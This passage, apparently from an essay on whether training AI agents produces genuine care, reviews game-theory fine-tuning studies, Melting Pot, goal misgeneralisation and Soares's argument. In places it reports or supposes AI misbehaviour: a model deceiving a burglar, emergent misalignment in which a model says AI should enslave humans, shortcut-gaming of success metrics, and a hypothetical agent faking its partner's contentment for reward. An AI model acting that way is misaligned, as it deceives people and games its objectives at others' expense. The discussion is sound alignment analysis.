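The agents in the previous sections started training without any knowledge of people. Before a language model is fine-tuned on a simple reward, it has already learned descriptions of humanlike values from a vast body of human writing, including novels, advice columns, ethics textbooks and explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it cooperates after fine-tuning, the new training may only have selected behaviour that the model could already produce. This is the main problem with using such results to support the compact value generator hypothesis.

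A standard result about fine-tuning shows how this selection works. Designers usually penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, so that it can still write sensibly. Let p(a) be the probability that the original model gives answer a, r(a) the reward for that answer and τ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the penalty then gives answer a a probability proportional to

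p(a) × exp(r(a)/τ).

The reward therefore raises or lowers the probability of answers the original model could already give. If a model cooperates in 20% of its answers and cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting, ideal training raises cooperation to about 65% when τ is 1 and to about 93% when τ is 0.5. An answer that the original model would never give stays at zero probability. Real training only approximates this formula, and a long run can move a model far from its original behavior. Still, we can't interpret a fine-tuned model's cooperation without knowing how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

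### What models do without game training

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) measured how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, behaved before fine-tuning. One of their games was a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first player and returned cooperation 98% of the time as second player. People in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs did so 30% and 31% of the time. People also cooperated more when it paid better, while GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have followed a fixed rule to cooperate when possible. Two OpenAI models built for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in this game.

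Changing the story around a game can also have a large effect on cooperation. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had nine models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a shared fund. The neutral version had no moral content. In the others, cooperating meant reporting earnings truthfully to a business partner, respecting users' privacy or making a cleaning product without harming the environment. The moral stories raised cooperation in all nine models without any change to their weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, and even Qwen-3-235B, which never cooperated in the neutral games, reached 7.9%.

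GPT-4o cooperated about 97% of the time in one study's neutral game and 20% in the other's. The games aren't directly comparable, because Backmann and colleagues averaged results over partners that always cooperated and partners that always defected. Still, GPT-4o's starting points differ so much that it has no single "natural" level of cooperation for fine-tuning to improve on.

Some recent models also help another agent even when they lose by it, without any training on the game. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game with two agents. Each must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which one. To do so, the other agent must give up a small task of its own and pay a fee. It can then post an anonymous warning. As with the hidden gifts in the previous section, the agent that benefits may not know who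 helped.

In a controlled version, the partner's behaviour is fixed and the agent receives a share α of the value of the team's success. If the fee is k, the agent's own gain from checking is

α − 0.35 − k.

With a fee of 0.1, checking benefits the agent only if its share is above 0.45, although it benefits the team at any share. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when it would lose 0.05 points overall by doing so, and always checked when it would gain 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of the decisions where this was against its own interest, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. Both Anthropic models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their written explanations they sometimes gave the other agent's safety as the reason for checking.

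Fable 5's willingness to help depended heavily on how the game was set up. When it had to play the whole game itself, it checked only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Taken alone, the earlier result would look like strong evidence of a caring value if an experimenter had just fine-tuned Fable 5 on a cooperation game.

### Four rewards for a small model

Tennant and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt showed a payoff table and both players' previous moves, then asked for the action that would achieve the highest score. The prompts called the actions "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation or the game's name, so that the model would be less likely to repeat what it had read about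 the game.

They trained separate copies with different rewards. Every copy also lost 6 points for an answer that was neither of the two actions.

| Type | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own payoff |
| Norm-based | −3 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Collective | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| Mixed | The model's own payoff, with the same −3 penalty |

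The collective reward is the team reward from the theory section, with a coupling weight of 1. Under the mixed reward, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting if the partner has just cooperated, and 1 point less if the partner has just defected. A good learner should therefore copy its partner's last move.

Tennant and colleagues trained each model for 1,000 episodes, with a small batch of rounds per episode, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. In the main experiments, the partner played tit-for-tat. The selfish model learned to defect almost every time, and the norm-based model almost never defected against a cooperator. The collective model learned to cooperate. The mixed model kept to the norm while cooperating about half the time overall. Results were similar when two models trained against each other, though models with the collective and mixed rewards defected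 somewhat more.

The selfish model defected, even though a selfish player with some foresight earns more against tit-for-tat by cooperating. This is probably because the training credited each answer only with the payoff from its own round, so the model had no reason to consider how its partner would respond. If so, foresight can't explain the other models' cooperation, which is an advantage of the design.

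During training, the norm-based model also became more likely to cooperate in general, although its reward didn't require this. It got 0 points whatever it did after a partner defected, so always cooperating was a safe way to avoid the penalty.

Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then switched them to the norm-based or collective reward. These models became more cooperative, and in later tests they behaved much like models that had never had selfish training. This suggests that the selfish strategy was easy to replace. Training in the other direction might work just as well, so care instilled this way might not last.

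The experiment provides little evidence about how the model's starting point contributed. The original Gemma model usually failed to answer with one of the permitted actions, so its level of cooperation in the game is unknown. Tennant and colleagues also told it to act on one of the two moral principles, but it still did not give usable answers, so they could not check whether a prompt would have brought out the same behaviour as the fine-tuning.

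### A habit of cooperating

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the strategies would transfer by giving the trained models four other games with new action names, "action3" and "action4". The partner now chose its moves at random, so the models saw every kind of previous move.

The collective model cooperated almost every time in all five games. To judge whether this reflects concern for joint welfare, we need to know which action such concern would favour. The table gives the average total payoff per round against a partner that chooses each action half the time. We calculated these averages from the study's payoffs.

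| Game | Total if the model always cooperates | Total if it always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

In Chicken, both players do badly if neither gives way. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to choose the same action but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, two "defectors" get 4 points each, two "cooperators" get 1 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. The word "defect" is misleading here, since both players do best when both defect.

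In the first four games, always cooperating is at least as good for the pair as always defecting, so a habit of cooperating and a concern for joint welfare predict the same choices. They predict different choices only in Defective Coordination, where a concern for joint welfare would lead a model to defect. The collective model cooperated anyway, giving up about 3 points per round, which is the strongest reason to think that it had learned a habit.

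Tennant and colleagues give a similar explanation. Mutual cooperation was always best in the training game, so the model may have learned a general bias towards it, whatever the payoffs. They also suggest that the model may have been unable to use its partner's previous move. This can't explain the failure in Defective Coordination, because a random partner's last move doesn't predict its next one and defecting is better on average.

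In training, "action1" meant cooperating and "action2" meant defecting. When a test prompt swapped these meanings in the payoff table, the models tended to keep choosing the word they had learned, whereas a model choosing based on the payoffs would have switched. As a result, the selfish model looked very moral, and the models trained with moral rewards looked worse.

The new names in the main test don't fully solve this problem, because a model could treat action3 as the new action1 just for having the lower number. Position in the table mattered too. When Tennant and colleagues reversed both the rows and the columns, the selfish models cooperated about as often as they had defected before. They seem to have learned to choose whichever action appeared at the bottom left.

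Some of the evidence favours real generalisation. In these tests the norm-based model mostly defected after its partner had defected but almost never after its partner had cooperated, so it was responding to its partner's last move rather than repeating one action. The models also behaved much the same when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. But when the prompt replaced the payoffs with a story about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, their choices became closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training. A caring value should show most clearly in a situation like this, where one person can spare another some work.

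Tennant and colleagues conclude that some of the moral strategies transferred and that their method is a promising general way to align language model agents. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that the results don't establish that the model generalised, because the training and test games were too similar and the training was too long. They also point out that the reward depended only on the model's choice of action, not on its reasoning.

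Researchers tried to get better results using everyday moral scenarios. For 680 difficult dilemmas with two options each, they had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the option that fitted a given moral theory and explain why. They then trained Qwen-3-4B with rewards for both its choice and its reasoning. On scenarios held back from training, training for utilitarianism raised the model's score for agreement with that theory by 0.757 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training for duty-based ethics instead raised the corresponding score by 0.450.

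This is a wider test than five payoff tables, although the new scenarios come from the same collection and have the same two-option format. A simple habit of choosing the first option may still explain some of the result, since that option was the duty-based choice in 74.7% of the test scenarios. More importantly, the pretraining confound is larger here, because one language model supplied moral reasoning for another to reproduce, and both had already been trained on a great deal of moral philosophy. The result may help someone who wants a model to follow a particular moral theory, but it provides very little evidence about whether a drive can produce care.

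### Why two different agents made the same fair offers

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked examples instead of rewarding its choices. They made one "rational" agent and one "moral" agent, using 400 examples for each. Every example gave the payoffs of a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, followed by step-by-step reasoning and the best choice for an agent of that type.

The rational agent maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent maximises

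(1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player acted the same way),

with κ set to 0.5. The second part represents the Kantian idea of acting only as one would want everybody to act.

This formula does not include the other player's payoff. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it favours cooperation when κ is at least 1/3, which is also the threshold for the coupling weight w. An agent that cares about its partner would therefore make the same choices, at the same weight, as an agent that cares only about its own payoff in a world of people like itself. So even a perfect copy of this moral agent would not have a caring value as defined here.

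Lu and colleagues then tested both agents on the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and two games the agents had not trained on. In the Trust Game, one player can invest money that grows, and the other decides whether to return some of it. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers an equal or unequal split, and the other can refuse an unequal split, leaving both with little.

| Average behaviour | Untuned | Rational | Moral |
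|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Returns cooperation as second player | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Returns money in the Trust Game | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Offers an equal split | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The rational and moral agents both always offered an equal split, and their cooperation as first player did not distinguish them either. But when the other player had already cooperated and could no longer respond, the moral agent usually cooperated in return and the rational agent never did. This test removes the partner's ability to retaliate, as recommended in the theory section for separating care from foresight.

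The agents' predictions help explain the equal offers. An equal split gives the proposer 50 points for certain. In the version where an unequal offer gives the proposer 60 points if accepted and 10 if refused, it earns more on average only if the other player accepts more than 80% of the time. When the proposer can get 85, the threshold is about 53%. In all six versions of the game, both agents predicted acceptance rates below the level at which an unequal offer would earn more. A purely selfish player with those expectations should therefore offer an equal split, so fair offers in this game may show only that the proposer expects unfair ones to be refused.

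Neither agent followed its theory closely when responding to offers. If the split was 85 to 15, a responder who refused got 10 points instead of 15, so the rational agent should have accepted, but it never did. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player would accept any offer, but the moral agent accepted this one only 2% of the time.

Fine-tuning also left some of GPT-4o's earlier tendencies in place. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula to each agent's choices that included a weight on guilt, or dislike of being ahead of the other player. They built the training examples with a guilt weight of zero, but the estimated weight fell only from 0.61 in untuned GPT-4o to 0.44 in the moral agent. They warn that these numbers describe behaviour and do not measure what happens inside the model. Even so, the result is roughly what we would expect if fine-tuning adjusts existing behaviour more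 than it builds new motives.

Fine-tuning produced a clear difference between the two agents that short prompts did not. When Lu and colleagues told untuned GPT-4o to act either selfishly or morally, it cooperated a lot under both instructions and responded poorly to the payoffs.

### More cooperation and less welfare

Measures of cooperation can rise while the players become worse off. Malenfant tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, on several games, using automatic methods to rewrite their prompts without changing the model weights. In one set of tests, the aim was to improve the result for the whole group. The next table shows the results for a version of the Trust Game under GEPA, which repeatedly revises a prompt in response to its score. The cooperation measure is the share of cases in which the agents did what the game's designer judged best, such as investing and reciprocating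 when appropriate.

| | Cooperation measure | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original prompt | 12.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, improved prompt | 100% | 60.1% |
| OLMo-7B, original prompt | 42.2% | 95.8% |
| OLMo-7B, improved prompt | 100% | 60.1% |

This would look like a complete success from the first column alone. The two measures don't always conflict. In a Stag Hunt, the same method raised Qwen3-4B's cooperation measure from 83.3% to 100% and social welfare from 53.4% to 59.6%. We therefore need to measure welfare separately in each game.

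Cooperation can also harm people outside the game. Lu and colleagues had their models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged the firms to keep prices high, untuned GPT-4o, which had been very cooperative in the earlier games, set near-monopoly prices. The moral agent set the lowest prices of the three, though still above the competitive level. When the prompt encouraged competition, the moral agent charged less than a profit-maximising competitor would. Its training seems to have made it less willing to cooperate with the other firm. This was good for customers, a benefit that a game with only two players and no customers could not have shown.

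### Larger models and shortcuts

Malenfant also fine-tuned open models with up to 32 billion parameters on the game of hidden hazards. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from scripted examples in which agents checked for a hazard, posted a warning and acted on the warnings they received. Malenfant then trained some of the models further with reinforcement learning.

SmolLM3-3B improved greatly. The share of games in which both agents made the right choice rose from 0.9% to 64.7%, and successful information sharing rose from 3.7% to 68.3%. Qwen3-0.6B learned only part of the behaviour. It went from almost never checking to checking 74.5% of the time, but it shared the information successfully in only 6.0% of cases, and the team succeeded in 0.7% of games. An experimenter who measured only how often agents made the sacrifice of checking would have called Qwen3-0.6B highly prosocial,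 even though it rarely helped.

Larger models did not respond more reliably to supervised fine-tuning. OLMo3.1-32B's success rate rose from 27.3% to 35.7%, but results varied widely between runs and it shared slightly less information than before. Qwen3.6-27B stayed at 0.9%. These models may have had less to gain from copying the scripts, or they may have needed more training. The results give no sign that the same fine-tuning instils cooperation more deeply in larger models.

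The clearest example of a shortcut comes from Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model. Malenfant improved its prompts with GEPA, without changing its weights. Its team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%. The option with the highest advertised value was always the unsafe one, so the model chose the next best and no longer needed anyone's help.

Malenfant then kept the improved prompts but changed where the hazards were. Success dropped to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on advertised value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. With its original prompt, the same model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games, respectively. Like swapping the action names in the Gemma experiment, this test revealed a rule that works only under the training conditions.

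Agents with the same perfect score can also have learned different things. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% with each of three separately improved prompts. With one prompt, it always checked, and it still succeeded when the hazards moved. With the other two, it almost never checked, and it failed in the same way as Muse Spark.

Malenfant prevented the shortcut by changing the training cases. Each case came in several versions that looked identical but had different hidden hazards, so no rule based on appearances could solve them all. A prompt got extra credit for checking only if checking led to a better result than not checking. Under these prompts, Muse Spark checked every time and succeeded in all three arrangements of hazards. This shows that training can favour a more robust form of helping, but it doesn't show why the model helps, because the method directly rewards useful checks.

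### Making self and other look alike inside the model

An earlier method tried to change how a model represents other people instead of rewarding what it does. In 2024, Carauleanu and colleagues introduced self-other overlap training, which makes a model's internal activity more similar when it processes statements about itself and about somebody else. Suppose one prompt asks where the model would look for a valuable object and another asks where it would send someone else to look. If A_self and A_other are the lists of internal activations that the two prompts produce at a chosen layer of the network, the loss to be minimised is

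L = average of (A_self − A_other)²,

taken over all the numbers in the lists. The loss is zero if the model represents the two cases identically.

In the main test, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms to go to. One room holds the model's most valuable possession, so the model has a reason to send the burglar to the other. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% after the training.

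The idea is close to Millidge's account of empathy by default, but Millidge expected the overlap to arise from ordinary learning, whereas here the designers impose it. Byrnes's objection to Millidge also applies here, because further learning could undo the overlap.

The model's behavior in the test scenario also has a simpler explanation. It may have learned to name the room with the valuable object no matter who asks, which would remove the deception without giving the model any interest in the other person's welfare. Besides, many kind people would lie to a burglar, especially to protect someone else's property. Testing whether the training produces something like care would require situations where honesty and kindness lead to different answers, or where helping requires the model to notice that the other person wants something the model itself would not want.

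### Can narrow training make a model broadly kinder?

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far beyond the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

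If training a model on one bad habit can make it worse in general, training it on cooperation might make it kinder in general. But this would not strongly support the compact value generator hypothesis. The bad habit most likely spreads because the model has already learned from human writing which kinds of behaviour go together, so a little training on one changes the others. Cooperation training could improve behaviour broadly in the same way. The connections between fairness, honesty and compassion would then come from the text, and ultimately from the people who wrote it, rather than from the reward.

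A control experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests when to expect such a change. They fine-tuned another model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The change apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

By the same reasoning, choosing "action1" from a table of numbers should do little to make a model kinder, because nothing about the choice suggests kindness. This would fit the near-random answers Tennant and colleagues got from their models in the story about cleaning the flat. The training did have some effect on prompts that mentioned a game and two actions but gave no payoffs. For example, the selfish models tended to choose action4 after a partner had chosen action3, which would count as exploiting a cooperator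 in the original game. Tennant and colleagues suggest that selfish motivation learned in one situation may lead to selfish behaviour elsewhere. But without payoffs there was nothing to gain, so a habit of choosing certain words explains this result at least as well.

Training examples that discuss morality openly should be more likely to affect behavior outside the games. Lu and colleagues report that their fine-tuning made GPT-4o more resistant to attempts to get around its safety rules, less biased on a test of social stereotypes and less likely to refuse harmless requests. These effects are surprisingly broad for a few hundred examples about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But practice in careful step-by-step reasoning might also help with all three, so we could attribute them to moral training only if they appeared in the moral agent and not in the rational one.

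Fine-tuning on a game may also have less room to improve a model's behavior than to harm it. Companies have usually trained a model like GPT-4o to be helpful and harmless before anyone fine-tunes it on a game, so it already gives kind answers to most ordinary questions. A fairer comparison would start from a model without that training, though the pretraining confound would remain unless the experimenters could also remove most of what the model had read about how people treat one another.

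## Whether cooperation survives a new partner, a new world or greater ability

Children who learn to share at home usually also share, at least some of the time, with people their parents have never met. If artificial agents acquired values in a similar way, their cooperation should also transfer to settings that differ from the one they trained in. The fine-tuned Gemma model failed a simple test of this when it kept cooperating in a game where cooperating left both players worse off. Researchers have run larger tests on agents trained from scratch, but most of these tests change the partners and not the physical world.

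### Meeting strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 small worlds with more than 80 test scenarios. Several worlds are versions of familiar games, including Cleanup, Commons Harvest and the Stag Hunt. Agents first train together in one world for a billion steps each. The researchers then stop the agents' learning and place them among strangers, agents that trained separately and often behave in a fixed way. In Cleanup, for instance, one kind of stranger cleans the river only if others are cleaning it.

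A scenario is in "resident mode" if the tested agents outnumber the strangers, and in "visitor mode" if the strangers outnumber them. Residents have to keep cooperating when a few outsiders arrive, while visitors have to work out the local customs. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what happens when everyone behaves as it does. The score is the average reward of the tested agents. A score of 0 usually corresponds to acting at random, and a score of 1 to an agent trained directly on that scenario.

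Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a version with team reward. Overall, the team-reward agents did worse. In the Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, two of the algorithms scored about as well in training with either reward, but among strangers the team-reward versions scored closer to random play. The researchers think defectors could exploit these agents because they had only practised cooperating with cooperators. In Cleanup, by contrast, only team-reward agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

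Melting Pot's score leaves out what the strangers earn, so an agent can score low even if its concern for others transferred. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that cooperates with a defector earns one point less than it would by defecting, but raises the pair's total. An agent that maximises its team reward would therefore cooperate and score a point lower.

Leibo and colleagues measured the strangers' earnings separately and found that strangers usually earned more alongside team-reward agents. We would expect this if the agents' concern for others had transferred, but also if they had a fixed habit of cooperating, as the Gemma model seemed to. The strangers did not benefit in the worlds based on cooking and chemistry, where the team-reward agents had never learned the task properly and made poor partners.

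In one of the chemistry worlds, agents trained with one algorithm did well together but badly in the test where copies of a single agent filled every place. Some had learned specialised roles that relied on other agents doing the rest of the work. A group can therefore cooperate well even though its members have not learned to cooperate in general.

### Winning without helping

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. A public contest in 2023 used four of the worlds, with 7 to 16 players each. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which ran every entry on 51 scenarios the teams had not been able to inspect. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

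The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its designers wrote a separate set for each world and refined them by watching how they performed. The rules included a way to tell teammates from strangers. Teams whose own agents earned a lot were often bad for strangers, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In one recorded episode, two teammates cooperated to kill the only stranger and divide the territory between them, and the contest's scoring rewarded them for it.

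Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to separate prosocial abilities from general competence. They used labels for what each scenario demands and kept seven demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. In their statistical model, an entry's expected score is the product of seven factors, one per demand. If a scenario makes that demand, the factor is θ, the entry's ability to meet it. Otherwise, the factor is ρ, the entry's base chance of doing well when nothing prosocial is required.

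A less reciprocal entry can have a higher expected score than a more reciprocal one, even in a scenario that requires only reciprocity. Suppose one entry has ρ = 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6, and another has ρ = 0.85 and a reciprocity ability of 0.9. The first has an expected score of 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44, and the second has an expected score of 0.85⁶ × 0.9, or about 0.34.

Something like this seems to have happened in the contest. The higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra reward. The estimates for individual abilities are rough because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, but the contest ranking is clearly a poor measure of how prosocial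 an entry was.

The next contest, in 2024, used language models instead of agents trained from scratch. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams wrote code around the same Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion parameters. Their agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike, agree on a pub, form an alliance between villages and play games on a reality show. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five agents clearly beat a baseline built to act rationally. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. Gemma had already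 been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, so we can learn little about simple drives from these results. They do suggest that a model with this training can still cooperate poorly in an unfamiliar situation.

### The right skill and the wrong goal

A change in the physical world can cause a different kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The agent had learned to go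 right, which had earned the same reward in training as reaching the coin.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but a little variety is not always enough. In a similar test, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

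In Yoshida and Man's five-cell food-sharing gridworld, the hungry Partner never leaves the left end. A Possessor that carries food there and passes it may have learned to relieve the Partner's hunger, or it may have learned only to make that delivery whenever a certain number drops. If the Partner moved to another cell and the Possessor still took the food to the old place, we would conclude that it had learned a delivery route. The two-dimensional field is a better test because both agents move around, but it still has only one type of partner with one type of need.

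Another CoinRun experiment leaves it unclear whether such an agent has a single goal. These agents have one component that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward, and the estimates were highest when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, rather than stopping where the estimates were highest. A caring value is supposed to be a lasting motive, and an agent whose estimates and actions point to different goals may not have such a motive.

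Goal misgeneralisation can also support the compact value generator hypothesis by showing how a means can turn into an end. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An agent that helped others because helping led to reward might likewise go on helping after the reward stopped.

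However, it is hard to predict which means an agent will come to treat as an end. In a social example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that was supposed to learn to visit rewarding places instead learned to imitate a demonstrator. Following the demonstrator may look friendly, and it works well if the demonstrator knows where to go. But an agent with this goal would have no reason to help a demonstrator in trouble.

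### Three gaps between a gridworld and a childhood

The agents in these experiments differ from children in the size of the learner, the variety of its world and the range of its options. Closing one of these gaps does not close the others, though researchers often describe all three as a problem of scale.

A gridworld agent with one partner and five possible actions might use a network that takes ten numbers as input and has a single hidden layer of 16 to 64 units. Such a network has between about 260 and 1,030 adjustable numbers, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections.

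Agents sometimes get more practice than a young child, but with less variety. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has lived through about 79 million waking seconds by the age of five. At one decision per second, an agent in Melting Pot has had over twelve times as much practice, all of it with the same few partners in a single world that usually reset after 1,000 steps. The child has dealt with parents, siblings, babies, pets, doctors and bullies, in many places and over several years.

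| | Small gridworld agent | Melting Pot agent | Five-year-old child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Hundreds of adjustable numbers, or about a thousand | A larger network with vision and memory | A brain with trillions of connections |
| Variety | One partner with one need | Up to 15 partners in one world | Many kinds of people and animals |
| Options | Move, eat, pass | Move, collect, use a beam on others | Talk, lie, comfort, tease, hide, make friends |

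A bigger network would let an agent represent more about its partner, which might make its help more accurate. It might also make the agent better at satisfying its drive without helping, as people do when they look away from a friend's suffering. Greater ability could therefore strengthen or weaken cooperation, and we can't learn which from agents too simple to find those other ways of satisfying the drive.

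More variety breaks the accidental connections that lead to goal misgeneralisation, provided the designers vary the right things. Varying the Partner's position would show whether the Possessor has only learned a route, but not whether it would help a partner that needed rest instead of food.

The range of actions may be the most serious gap, because training in a world can't show what an agent would do with an action that the world lacks. Suppose we gave the Possessor a new action that paints a contented expression on the Partner. In the version with the self-decoder, the Possessor estimates the Partner's hunger from its expression, and the Possessor's reward depends on that estimate. If the Partner's energy is −0.5, its drive is 0.25, and one meal reduces the drive to 0.16. With a weight of 0.5 and a scaling constant of 100, the meal earns the Possessor 4.5 points. Painting the expression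 so that the Partner appears to be at its set point earns 12.5 points at once. An agent that had reliably fed its partner would then have good reason to paint the expression instead and let the partner starve.

Most of these worlds leave out lying, among other things. Hardly any of them let an agent gain power that lasts beyond the episode, so we can't use them to learn whether it would stay considerate once nobody could refuse it anything. They also don't introduce new kinds of beings. People have had to decide whether to care about foreigners, farm animals and future generations, and have disagreed, but an agent that has only met copies of itself has never faced such a question.

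### Soares's argument that kindness is contingent

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues from four premises that training an AI among other agents will probably not make it kind. He is responding to the hopeful view that there may be only a few ways for a young mind to grow up successfully among others, and that coming to care about them may be a common one. Some evidence supports this view. People are fairly good at spotting those who only pretend to care, and sociopathy has not taken over the human population, so real concern for others seems to be an advantage.

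His first premise is that many mechanisms could serve the purpose that kindness served for our ancestors. Kind people had more children, presumably because others trusted them and allied with them. But an agent could also win trust through a record of honesty, by having a mind that others can easily read, or by merging with its allies. The experiments on agents trained from scratch support this premise quite well. Envy protected a shared orchard, a reward for influence led agents to release captives, and a good reputation was enough to make strangers cooperate.

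The second premise is that human kindness involves many details. Even a mind that adopts some of other people's goals has to settle how much weight to give them, how long to stay patient, how to guard against fakers, which kinds of cheating to notice, and when to treat someone as a friend instead of merely tolerating them. Soares expects that a very different mind would settle these details differently, often in ways we wouldn't call kindness.

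Third, Soares argues that empathy depends on how human minds happen to work. Like Millidge, he thinks it plausible that people feel others' pain because they represent other people much as they represent themselves. An AI might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself, and might have no single process that corresponds to pain. Soares claims only that the same incentives can affect different minds very differently, not that AIs will certainly lack empathy. The self-decoder fits this premise, because it worked in a world where both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way.

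Soares's last premise concerns what happens when a mind examines itself. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by giving up kindness altogether. Soares thinks small differences in how an AI settles such conflicts could lead to large differences in what it ends up valuing. The gridworld experiments provide no evidence on this, because their agents cannot reason about their own motives.

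Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a similar, shorter argument in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the entry *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they compare AIs to submarines, which move through water without quite swimming. An AI might similarly solve the problems that curiosity or kindness solved for us without having either. They also doubt that evolution would reliably produce kindness and true friendship again if it started over with primates.

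The entry adds that our ancestors lived in tribal groups with limited ability to deceive each other or keep track of who was related to whom, and that both limits may have mattered. Hamilton's rule shows how the second could matter. Suppose helping lowers the helper's reproductive success by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4. Under Hamilton's rule, helping then spreads when relatedness is above 1/4. In a group where half of an individual's companions are full siblings (1/2) and half are cousins (1/8), the average relatedness is about 0.31. A drive to help everyone in the group can therefore spread if individuals cannot tell siblings from cousins, but if they can, selection favours helping only the siblings. General kindness towards companions would then exist because our ancestors could not tell which companions were close relatives, and nobody would think to include that limit in a training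 environment unless they were looking for it.

### Three replies

One reply is that kindness cannot be such a fluke, because something like it recurs in nature. Rats free trapped companions and capuchin monkeys share food. This is some evidence, but rats, monkeys and humans are all mammals and may have inherited much of the machinery behind this behavior from the same ancestors. More distantly related species would be stronger evidence if they showed care as well as helping. Ants feed their nestmates, but few people would explain this by compassion. Such examples support Soares's first premise at least as well as they support the reply.

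A better reply is that engineers do not need to repeat human evolution. Whatever accidents shaped our social instincts now affect us only through how our brains work. If researchers can learn how those instincts work, they can copy them without copying tribal life, scarce calories or slow neurons. Some people who make this reply agree with Soares that kindness will not appear by default and that recreating the original selection pressures would be hopeless. Byrnes's research programme also aims to copy the mechanism.

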